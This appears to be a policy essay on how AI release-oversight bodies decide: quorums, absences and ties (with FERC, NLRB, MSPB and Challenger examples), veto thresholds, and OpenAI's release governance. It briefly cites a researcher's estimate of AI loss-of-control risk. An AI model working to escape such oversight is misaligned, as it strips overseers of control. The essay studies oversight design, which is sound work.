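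To counter habitual approval, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Many organisations ask for reasons only when someone objects, which makes approval the easier choice. The paper also recommends limiting reviewers' workloads and auditing a sample of approvals.

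An overseer's employer could go further and copy the design of Anthropic's experiment by occasionally giving the signer a file with a serious fault planted in it. Major releases are too rare for this to yield precise statistics, but even one approval of a planted file would be informative. The employer would have to ensure that signing such a file could not release anything, just as approving the dangerous command in Anthropic's study never ran it.

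## Quorums, absences and tied votes

Even a committee that reaches its quorum, the attendance needed for a valid decision, may have too few members present to meet its approval threshold. For example, if a committee of seven needs a quorum of four and six votes for approval, five members can hold a valid meeting but cannot approve anything.

### One vote under four rules

Suppose a seven-member committee with a quorum of four is deciding on a release. Three members approve, two object and two are absent. The release is approved if the rule requires a majority of votes cast, but not if it requires a majority of all seven members.

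| Rule | Result | Effect of being absent |
|---|---|---|
| A release needs four approvals | Held, one approval short | Same as voting no |
| A release goes ahead unless four members object | Released, two objections short | Same as voting yes |
| A majority of those present decides | Released, three to two | None for either side |
| One objection blocks a release | Blocked | Same as voting yes |

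If the two absent members had attended and objected, the committee would have stopped the model under every rule. If both had attended and approved it, the committee would have stopped it only under the single-objection rule.

### How often too few members are available

Suppose a committee has five members, each independently available 80% of the time. All five are available 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>), and exactly four are available 41% of the time (5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2), so a quorum of four is met 74% of the time. Exactly three are available another 20% of the time, so a quorum of three is met 94% of the time.

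If the committee meets once about each of 100 models, it will lack a quorum for about 26 of them if the quorum is four, or about six if it is three. Those models will be deployed without the committee's review if the default is to proceed, and will wait if the default is to hold.

A second meeting makes a quorum much more likely when absences are short and unrelated. The chance of missing a quorum on two separate days is 0.3% if the quorum is three and 7% if it is four. A rule that releases models by default should therefore leave time for a second meeting before the deadline.

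Empty seats are a bigger problem because they leave fewer people who could attend. The table shows how often a meeting would lack a quorum if each remaining member were still available 80% of the time.

| Members in post | Quorum of three | Quorum of four |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 6% | 26% |
| Four | 18% | 59% |
| Three | 49% | Always |

A low quorum does better on these figures, but it lets fewer people decide. If three of the five members are present and a simple majority is enough, two people can approve a model. The committee could require three approvals regardless of attendance, but then a single objector could block a release whenever only three members came.

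An odd number of seats also does not prevent ties, since exactly four of the five members are available 41% of the time. Those four tie about 5% of the time if each has a 90% chance of approving a model, and 37.5% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Ties are therefore most common on disputed models, where a real decision matters most.

Absences are often related. Members take the same holidays, resign over the same quarrel or lose their jobs when a new president or chief executive arrives. In the extreme case, all five members are away for the same 20% of the time, so the committee lacks a quorum for that 20%, whether it needs three members or four. For a quorum of three, that is more than triple the earlier figure of 6%. A low quorum protects a committee only from scattered absences, and meeting again the next day won't help if everyone is still away.

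### Staying away on purpose

Members can also stay away deliberately to secure the default outcome. A committee of n members with a quorum of q cannot act if n − q + 1 of them are absent, so three members can block a committee of seven with a quorum of five.

Accidental absences make it easier to prevent a vote by leaving. If the committee in the example had a quorum of five, its two objectors could do this because two other members were already missing. Their leaving would block the model's release if the default were to hold, but would release the model they opposed if the default were to proceed.

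Legislators openly stay away to block bills. Oregon's Senate needs 20 of its 30 members present, and Republican senators in the minority repeatedly denied it that quorum. In 2022 the state's voters barred legislators with ten or more unexcused absences in a session from serving the following term. Some senators walked out again in 2023 anyway, evidently caring more about blocking a bill than about keeping their seats. The state's supreme court upheld the penalty.

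Another response is to change who counts as present. Until 1890, members of the US House of Representatives could deny the House a quorum by sitting in the chamber and refusing to answer the roll call. Speaker Thomas Reed ended the tactic by counting them as present. An AI oversight committee could similarly count members who attended the start of a meeting and then left. It should be more reluctant to count people who never came, because a quorum is meant to ensure that enough members have considered the evidence.

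### Ties at the energy commission

Before the 2021 tie over PJM's auction rules, an earlier tie at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had also let a change take effect. In February 2014 the operator of New England's grid filed the results of an auction that paid generators to be available in a future year. Competition had been weak, and the region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016).

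FERC had four members at the time. Two wanted a hearing on whether sellers had used market power to raise the price. The other two would have approved the rates, and one of them, the chair, thought FERC had no authority to question the price if the auction had followed approved rules. FERC did not act by its 15 September deadline, and the next day it issued a *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2014).

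The court found that it could not review this tie. The judges acknowledged the awkward consequence that "we lack jurisdiction in what may be the hardest cases".

They contrasted FERC, where Congress had not planned for ties, with the Federal Election Commission, where it had. The election commission has six members, no more than three from one party, so it ties regularly. If it ties on whether to investigate a complaint, it must dismiss the complaint, and the complainant has a statutory right to sue. Courts then examine the reasons of the members who voted to dismiss.

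Congress's 2018 amendment gave opponents of FERC's rate changes a similar right. It covers missing quorums and two-to-two splits caused by "vacancy, incapacity, or recusal" (recusal means stepping aside from a case), but it doesn't mention a member who simply stays away. If a fifth commissioner skipped a vote to create a tie, the rate change would still take effect, and opponents might again have no order to challenge.

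FERC's commissioners tied twice in the autumn of 2021, and both times the proposed change took effect by default. Richard Glick and Allison Clements supported new auction rules for the PJM grid, while Mark Christie and James Danly opposed them. Two weeks later, Christie and Danly supported a new electricity trading platform in the Southeast, and Glick and Clements opposed it. Each pair therefore won only when it supported the change.

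The Southeast case also shows that it can be hard to determine when an overseer failed to act. The 60-day deadline fell on a Sunday, and the Monday was a public holiday. FERC counted that Monday as the day it had failed to act, and rejected the opponents' objections as two days late. The D.C. Circuit moved the deadline to the Tuesday in *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023). The period for objections then also ended on a holiday, so it was extended too, and the opponents had filed on time.

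That ruling came 21 months after the tie and only sent the objections back to FERC for consideration. The platform had been operating since November 2022. An AI law could avoid such disputes by requiring the overseer to publish a dated notice when a deadline passes, and by starting the appeal period on the notice's date.

Appeals after a tie are also hard to win. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), electricity generators argued that a divided commission had no collective reasons for a court to uphold. The Third Circuit rejected this argument because it would let any opponent cancel a rate change just by suing. The court instead asked whether the two commissioners who supported the change had given rational reasons based on the evidence.

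The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition* defended that approach in 2024, arguing that the supporters' reasons deserve the same deference as a majority's. If an AI law copied this and let releases proceed by default, two evaluators who thought a model was safe could prevail, with defensible reasons, over two who thought it was dangerous. The right to appeal would protect the public from careless reasoning, but nobody would have to resolve the disagreement.

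A missing quorum can have the same effect as a tie. Troutman Energy Report explained that the results of another New England auction took effect in 2019 because FERC lacked a quorum in that case. FERC can sometimes reconsider the outcome later. When opponents appealed a different change that had taken effect without a quorum, the commission waited until it had enough members, asked the court to return the case and then voted on it. This remedy works for electricity rates because a regulator can change them later, but it does not work for model weights that have already been published.

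### Boards that stop working

At other agencies, a missing quorum stops decisions. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two within days. It therefore gave all its powers to a group of three, including one of the two who were about to leave. The law lets such a group act with a quorum of two, so the two remaining members decided almost 600 cases in 27 months.

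A steel company that had lost two of those cases challenged the arrangement. In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a group could hold the board's powers only while it had three members. Two could decide a case if the third had stepped aside from it, but not if the third seat was empty. The Court reasoned that otherwise the board could satisfy the law by including a third member whose term expired a minute later.

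The two members had reason to believe this arrangement was lawful. The Justice Department had advised the board in 2003 that it was, and one appeals court had upheld it. The danger for AI is that a developer releases a model based on a sign-off that a court later finds invalid.

The board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox and left it with two members. Courts briefly reinstated her, but otherwise the board could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members that December. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed one new member and gave another a second term (Wiessner, 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*). That brought the board to four members, one more than it needs for a quorum.

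This margin is thin because the Supreme Court has since ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ending legal protection against dismissal for members of independent agencies. *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) warns that one dismissal plus one vacancy could stop the board again.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees whose agencies have dismissed or disciplined them, had a much longer stoppage. The three-seat board lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 and had no members for the last three of those years. Its only earlier lapse was a brief one in 2003, according to Government Executive (2022).

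While the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum, its administrative judges continued to make initial decisions, but nobody could rule on requests to review them. When the quorum returned, 3,793 cases were waiting, according to the Board's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory* (2023). An employee whose dismissal a judge had upheld could spend years out of the job waiting for a final decision. The halt therefore favored the agency, since it usually left the agency's action in place.

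The board needed more than two years to catch up. In October 2024 it still had 226 of the old cases left, according to Government Executive's *Federal employee appeals board has nearly eliminated the backlog* (2024). Only nine remained by the end of April 2025, but the board had lost its quorum again. One member's term had expired in February, and in April the Supreme Court lifted an order that had kept another in office after the White House dismissed her, according to Fedweek's *Backlog Starting to Build again at MSPB*. About 1,300 cases were waiting that September, according to Mondaq. The Senate restored the quorum in October.

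Neither default copes well with an AI evaluator that stops for five years, so a law needs a way to keep the overseer working.

### Keeping a committee able to decide

Deputies are the simplest remedy for ordinary absences. If each of the five members has a deputy who is also available 80% of the time, somebody can fill each seat 96% of the time. The committee would then miss a quorum of four at only about 1.5% of meetings, instead of 26%. Deputies should follow each review from the start, as alternate jurors follow a trial, because someone who first sees the file on the day of the vote can contribute little to the decision. They should also take holidays at different times from the members they replace. But if the official who appoints members also appoints their deputies, that official can leave both posts empty.

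Delegating decisions to staff works during longer gaps if the law clearly allows it. The Supreme Court said its 2010 ruling did not cast doubt on the labour board's earlier delegations to its general counsel and regional directors. In February 2017, just before it lost its quorum, FERC authorised staff to suspend new rates and then let them take effect, subject to customer refunds if the commission later found them too high.

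For AI, staff could likewise be allowed to extend a hold or approve a small preview, while only the full committee could approve general access or the release of weights. This would prevent a model from being released by default when the committee has no members, while still letting the developer make some progress. Giving staff full power to approve would also allow releases to continue, but it would remove the reason for having a committee, because an official who preferred the staff's decisions could leave the seats empty.

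Staff can also prepare decisions for members to sign later. According to the merit board's *FAQs Absence of Board Quorum* (2025), when the board had one member in 2025, its staff kept drafting decisions and the member kept voting on them, although the board could not issue them. The staff of an AI evaluator could likewise finish tests and draft findings, so that a new member would not have to start over.

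Automatic reappointment, or letting members stay until a successor arrives, prevents gaps when terms expire. The labour board's members have no such right. The merit board's members can stay for up to a year, which only delays the gap if nobody appoints a successor. An unlimited right to stay would solve that problem, but it would also let an official keep a compliant member for years without formally reappointing them. It also would not prevent gaps caused by dismissals, which helped leave both boards without a quorum in 2025.

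The law can ensure that an official who dismisses members of the oversight body does not gain from it. If releases proceed by default when a review deadline passes, the law could pause the deadline whenever the body lacks a quorum, so that dismissing members would delay releases. Opponents of AI could then block releases by refusing to appoint new members. To prevent this, the decision could pass after a fixed period to a substitute panel that the law had named in advance and that the same official could not dismiss.

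Written reasons are most useful after a tie, when members have considered the evidence and disagree. If two evaluators write that a model's safeguards failed a particular test and the other two write that the test was flawed, the developer knows which test to repeat. But written reasons can't replace a missing member, and nobody can write them when every seat is empty, as at the US Merit Systems Protection Board from 2019 to 2022.

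## Approval thresholds and the minority veto

Even when every member votes, a committee needs a rule for how many objections stop a release. If one is enough, each member has a veto. Requiring more objections lets through more models, both safe and unsafe.

### One panel under four thresholds

Suppose seven members review each model, and each independently objects to 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The table shows what share of each kind the panel blocks and the average cost of its mistakes per model. The costs are based on the earlier invented figures of a 2% risk, $50 billion of harm from an unsafe release and $200 million for holding back a safe model.

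| Objections needed to block | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Average cost if no recall is possible | Average cost if a recall avoids 90% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 52% | $104 million | $102 million |
| Two | 98.1% | 15% | $48 million | $31 million |
| Three | 90.4% | 2.6% | $101 million | $15 million |
| Four | 71% | 0.3% | $290 million | $30 million |

The cheapest rule requires two objections to stop a release when nobody can recall the model, and three when a recall avoids most of the harm. A panel could therefore let two members stop a release of downloadable weights but require three to stop a limited preview. A simple majority of four is never the cheapest rule here. Letting one member veto a release is cheapest only if an irreversible release would do more than about $212 billion of harm.

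### Majorities and single approvals

The oldest mathematical argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a choice between two options and assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters' errors are unrelated. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer.

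A majority of the seven-member panel recognises 71% of unsafe models, and a majority of 101 such members would recognise about 98%. But the same theorem implies that adding members makes a panel worse at recognising a danger that each member is more likely to miss than recognise. If each member recognises a subtle danger only 40% of the time, a majority of seven will catch 29% of models with that danger, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

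Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the competence and independence assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Giving every member the same detailed test report should make each more competent, but any mistake in the report then misleads them all.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how organisations combine people's errors. In its terms, a project needs approval at every level in a hierarchy, but only one approval in a polyarchy. Two reviewers as good as the panel's members would pass 81% of safe models and 16% of unsafe ones if both had to approve, or 99% and 64% if one approval were enough. Which structure is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do.

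Committees fall between these extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) look for the best committee size and level of consensus, given the cost of each extra evaluation. A larger panel may therefore not be worth the cost, even when it makes fewer mistakes.

The AI industry resembles a polyarchy, even if each developer runs its own reviews as a hierarchy. Suppose five developers each have a similar unsafe model and a panel like the one above. If each panel needs a majority of four objections to block release, there is an 82% chance that at least one developer releases the model. That chance falls to 9% if two objections are enough, and to 0.8% if one is. One cautious developer can't achieve these reductions by itself. If it never released the model and the other four kept majority voting, the chance would still be 75%.

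### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when several people can each take a step that affects everybody, the step is taken too often, even if all of them want what is best for everyone. Each person judges the step with some error, so whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic person's estimate, which is usually too high. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 expecting little harm, when many other people could have done so but had not.

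In the model, each person sees the true value of the step plus a random error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good, because the most pessimistic member then decides, and that member is usually too pessimistic. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

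On the seven-member panel, exactly one member objects to 37% of safe models but only 1.7% of unsafe ones. When one member objects and six approve, the probability that the model is unsafe therefore falls from 2% to about 0.09%. This is below the 0.4% at which holding becomes worthwhile when no recall is possible. With two objections the probability is 1.3%, and with three it is 15%.

As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people imagine their own opinion is the extreme one before they act on it. A member about to object alone would ask whether the evidence would still be convincing if the other six had looked at it and approved. In their calculations, under assumptions in which a single person should act on any estimate above zero, two people should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four people for one above 1.

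They also suggest discussion and majority voting. A majority vote comes close to the best possible result in their five-person example, but that example treats good and bad steps symmetrically. In the panel example, a false release is 250 times as bad as a false hold, which is why a threshold of two or three objections does better than a threshold of four.

One objection to discouraging people from acting alone is that mavericks have often brought about progress, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse could have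 been a useful correction if society was already too hostile to dissent. Even if lone actors have done well on average, that only weakly supports letting one company publish dangerous weights, because a single failure could outweigh many successes.

### Shared evidence and missing expertise

The panel's high detection rates depend on members making unrelated mistakes. But the members would probably read the same test results, and many might have trained at the same few companies.

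Suppose the tests miss the danger in one unsafe model in five, so each member is only as likely to object as if the model were safe, but members do better on the other unsafe models, so each still objects to 60% overall. The lone veto then blocks 90% of unsafe models instead of 99.8%, and the two-objection rule blocks 83% instead of 98.1%. The majority rule hardly changes, at 72%. Most of the extra protection from a low threshold comes from having several independent chances to notice a problem, and members who rely on the same tests have fewer such chances.

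Giving two members a different set of tests, or a separate budget to commission their own, would restore part of that protection, but adding members who read the same report would not.

Differences in expertise favour the lone veto. Suppose only one of the seven can recognise that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. This expert objects to such a model 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The two-objection rule blocks 33% of these models, whereas a lone veto blocks 79%.

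A panel can get much of this benefit without giving everyone a veto. If either the biology expert alone or any two members can block a release, the panel catches 65% of these models. It also blocks 20% of safe ones, compared with 15% under the ordinary two-objection rule and 52% when every member has a veto. The expert's veto could cover only biological risks, so the expert would need a second objection on matters where colleagues know as much.

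### When members anticipate one another's votes

Members may also change how they vote in response to the rule itself. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this idea to criminal juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. A juror's vote can change the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who assumes the others will do so may conclude that they saw strong evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite private doubts. If many jurors reason this way, a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than a jury with a lower threshold.

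The same reasoning applies to a lone veto over AI models, because a release then needs unanimous approval. A member's objection matters only if the other six approve, and if they do, the model is probably safe. With the losses assumed above and no recall, a member who has doubts should object only about 80% of the time if the others reason in the same way. The panel then releases about 1% of unsafe models, instead of the 0.16% it would release if members with doubts always objected, and still blocks 44% of safe ones. The lone veto is still the strictest rule in this example. If two objections are needed to block a release, a member with doubts should always object.

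Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. In a 2000 study by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, groups of three and six people voted on a problem similar to a jury's. Under unanimity, many participants voted strategically, choosing the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted more false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but the groups made fewer under unanimity.

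Discussion before the vote also makes the threshold less important. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) reports experiments with both shared and conflicting interests. When participants could not talk, there were large differences between majority, two-thirds and unanimous voting. When they could, the differences shrank and the groups made better decisions under every rule.

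Discussion helps less if members hide what they know. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* concludes that debate under a unanimity rule can be completely open only if everyone knows that all members want the same things. A panel that includes an executive who gets a bonus for launching would not meet that condition.

Whether members vote honestly also depends on what happens after an objection. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials to the jury model, so that one holdout leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. It finds conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity beats every other rule. An AI panel could create a similar incentive by requiring more testing after a single objection.

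High thresholds can also keep testing from ending too early. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that gathers evidence until enough members agree on either option. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule makes it easier for a few impatient members to end the process. But the committee needs broad agreement to reject as well as to approve. A veto that immediately rejects a release would also end testing early.

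Finally, members may leave the work to others, particularly if each knows that six colleagues are reading the same file. If this halves each member's chance of objecting to an unsafe model, from 60% to 30%, the two-objection rule catches only 67% of unsafe models. If a single objection were enough to block a model, three careful members would then do better than seven careless ones, catching 94% of unsafe models instead of 92% and blocking 27% of safe ones instead of 52%. Assigning each test to a named member would make careless reading easier to notice.

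### The engineers who could not stop Challenger

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended waiting. Rubber O-rings had to seal the boosters' joints against hot gas, and forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had got past a seal on that flight, so the engineers did not want to launch below that temperature.

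Thiokol could have stopped the launch. A NASA official, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the company's recommendation against launching but would not launch over the contractor's objections, according to testimony collected by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. But Thiokol's engineers could not use the company's veto themselves. During a break requested by its managers, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation, and Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him.

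The evidence was inconclusive. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. He and Lund both testified that NASA's reaction had left them trying to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas they normally had to prove it was safe. Lund admitted he hadn't noticed the change at the time. When the evidence is weak on both sides, whoever has to prove their case will usually lose, so this change had much the same effect as switching the default from hold to proceed.

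When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Afterwards, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, again argued for a delay. NASA managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. By morning, the director of the responsible NASA centre believed everyone agreed. Four more senior officials, including the launch director, later testified they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

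Letting any two engineers veto a launch would have stopped this one, but it might also have stopped many safe ones. If 30 engineers each independently objected to 10% of safe launches, 82% of safe launches would draw at least two objections. The veto therefore needs to be limited to a small, named group. NASA's safety staff were obvious candidates, but nobody had invited them to the call, as the Presidential Commission noted with surprise.

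A duty to report objections might have been enough in this case. The launch director testified that he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known about the engineers' advice. A short delay would also have caused little disruption. Thiokol's first suggestion that day was to wait until noon or the afternoon, although a NASA manager worried that a firm 53°F limit could ground the shuttle until April. An AI company could similarly let any evaluator send a written objection straight to the person who signs off, without giving every evaluator a veto.

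### Vetoes that protect interests

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any non-procedural resolution of the United Nations Security Council. The great powers made the veto a condition of joining in 1945, and they often use it to protect themselves or their allies. Bostrom and colleagues mention Soviet vetoes of applications for UN membership, American vetoes of resolutions criticising Israel, and Russian and Chinese vetoes over Syria. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine.

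Outsiders have difficulty telling such a veto from an honest disagreement. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. It may have believed this, but a government that cared only about its ally could have given the same reason.

The calculations for the seven-member panel do not apply to a veto holder who is protecting an interest. Such a member objects to any model that threatens that interest, whether or not it is safe, so the objection is weak evidence of risk. An international AI body might still have to offer vetoes to persuade powerful governments to join, and those governments could use them to block foreign rivals of their own developers. An investor's representative on a company's panel could instead refuse to veto a profitable launch. A rule can reduce both problems by transferring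 the veto to a substitute whenever its holder has a direct stake in the decision.

### Limiting a veto without making it useless

The lightest restraint on a veto is to require written reasons, which let others see whether an objection concerns safety. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has normally met within ten working days of each Security Council veto to debate it, but permanent members have continued to use their vetoes. Requiring reasons also discourages objections from members who have a well-founded worry but weak data, as the engineer Roger Boisjoly had before the Challenger launch. It would be fairer to ask objectors which test result would change their minds than to ask them to prove danger. It would also be fairer to require equally specific reasons from members who approve.

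Members can express weaker doubts if they are allowed to abstain. Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe, writing for the World Economic Forum (2015), favour a form of unanimity in which an abstention does not block a proposal, and report that it clearly outperformed ordinary unanimity in their laboratory experiments. An AI panel could require four approvals and no vetoes. Several members with mild doubts could then hold back a release by abstaining, and a single member with strong evidence could still veto it.

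A two-member veto filters out objections that only one member holds, even when that member has seen a real danger that the others can't see. The objector also needs a colleague who is willing to speak up. If the panel's chair controls everyone's promotion, finding a second objector may be much harder than assumed in the calculations.

A veto that only delays a release avoids some of these problems. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can usually delay a bill for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass it alone. Suppose one objection on the seven-member panel led to two more weeks of testing, after which two objections were needed to block the model. If the new tests raised each member's detection rate to 80% and cut false objections to 5%, the panel would still block 99.8% of unsafe models, but only 2.3% of safe ones. About half of all safe models would be released two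 weeks late. If the members learned nothing from the tests and voted as before, the panel would block the same models as under an ordinary two-objection rule.

An override lets others cancel a veto, and its effect depends on who they are. If all six other members must agree to override a lone objector, the rule blocks the same models as a two-objection rule, but the objector gets a hearing first. If five of the six are enough, it works like a three-objection rule. If the chief executive who wants the launch can override the veto, it is only advice, which is all that McDonald could offer NASA. After Soviet vetoes in 1950, the General Assembly gave itself the power to recommend action when the Security Council is deadlocked, but it has not replaced the Council because it can only recommend.

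| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Careless or openly self-interested objections | Discourages objectors whose evidence is incomplete |
| Two-member veto | Blocks based on one person's error | Misses dangers that only one expert recognises |
| Delaying veto | Permanent blocks on safe models | Gains little if nobody runs new tests |
| Override | One person's refusal deciding the matter | Becomes a formality if launch supporters control it |

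### When the holder of a veto is silent

In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Security Council in a dispute over who should represent China. When North Korea invaded South Korea that June, the Council recommended that UN members help defend the South. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, which could be read to mean that all of them must vote in favour. But the Council adopted the resolution without the Soviet Union, which could have attended and vetoed it. The Soviet delegate returned in August.

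An AI panel faces the same ambiguity if its rule gives members a veto without specifying how to count silence. Suppose each of the seven members fails to respond to one model in five, for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. The table compares counting silence as approval, which suits a proceed-by-default rule, with counting it as an objection, which suits a hold-by-default rule.

| Objections needed | If silence counts as approval | If silence counts as an objection |
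|---|---|---|
| One | Blocks 99.0% of unsafe and 44% of safe models | Blocks over 99.9% of unsafe and 90% of safe models |
| Two | Blocks 92.3% of unsafe and 10% of safe models | Blocks 99.5% of unsafe and 63% of safe models |

For safe models, the treatment of silence matters more here than whether the panel needs one objection or two to block a release. If silence counts as an objection, most of the safe models the panel holds back are waiting for a reply rather than for someone to resolve a safety concern. If silence counts as approval and two objections are needed, the panel releases about four times as many unsafe models as it would if everyone voted.

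When only one person holds a veto, nobody else can object if that person fails to respond. Suppose an officer objects to 60% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe models they review, but fails to respond in one case in five. If silence counts as approval, only 48% of unsafe models will be stopped. If it counts as an objection, 68% will be stopped, but so will 28% of safe models. Passing the veto to a deputy after a few days without an answer would let fewer unsafe models through under the first rule and block fewer safe ones under the second.

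## Who can approve and who can stop a release inside AI companies

No American law whose wording is public clearly blocks a frontier model's release when an official fails to respond, so the developer's own approval usually matters most. The leading companies publish procedures that name many reviewers, but they rarely state what happens if one doesn't respond.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

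OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally. It also covers major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights, and internal agents much more capable than earlier ones. Staff test each model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. If the model crosses a danger threshold, for example in biology or cybersecurity, the group also gets a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests.

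The chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision, so a release needs only one person's approval. The advisory group can neither refuse nor stall a release. Under the framework, leadership may decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The launch can therefore go ahead even if the group does nothing. Inaction by the chief executive would hold the model back, but a chief executive is unlikely to neglect a launch decision.

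The clause usefully stops a few advisers from blocking a model by not turning up and never explaining why. But OpenAI could have achieved this by giving the group a deadline and requiring leadership to disclose any release that went ahead without its advice. The clause as written does not require leadership to wait at all. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the framework, which makes the group responsible for assessing whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

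The framework sets no quorum for the group and hardly needs one, because the chair makes any final decision required. That prevents ties, but it also lets one person speak for a divided group. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but not who disagreed. If four of seven members opposed a launch and the chair recommended it, the file might contain only the chair's view.

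Leadership also appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. A member who objects too often can simply not be reappointed.

### The board committee that may halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has gained power since its creation. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee a few months later. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them. Reversing a release can withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, but it can't recall weights that someone has already downloaded.

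The committee got stronger powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitor the resulting agreements, explains that the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. It is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

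When the committee fails to meet, a release proceeds if the committee only has the power to halt it, but is held if the committee must approve it. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which rule applies, or which launches count as a matter of "safety and security".

The committee's quorum is not public either. Under Delaware corporate law, a majority of the directors then serving on a committee is a quorum unless the corporation's own documents set another number. By that rule, vacancies lower the number needed, so two remaining members could still act, unlike the two left on the labour board in 2010.

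Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Sworn testimony is better evidence than a policy document, but Kolter runs the committee, and he did not say which models were delayed, for how long or why.

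The committee may lack the capacity to do more. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised the government's testing centre, appears to fill that place. According to the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, he joined its board and the committee in September and will observe the company's board without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable.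 Given those views, he will probably not approve models out of habit, but he needs colleagues to agree with him, since nothing public suggests that one member has a veto.

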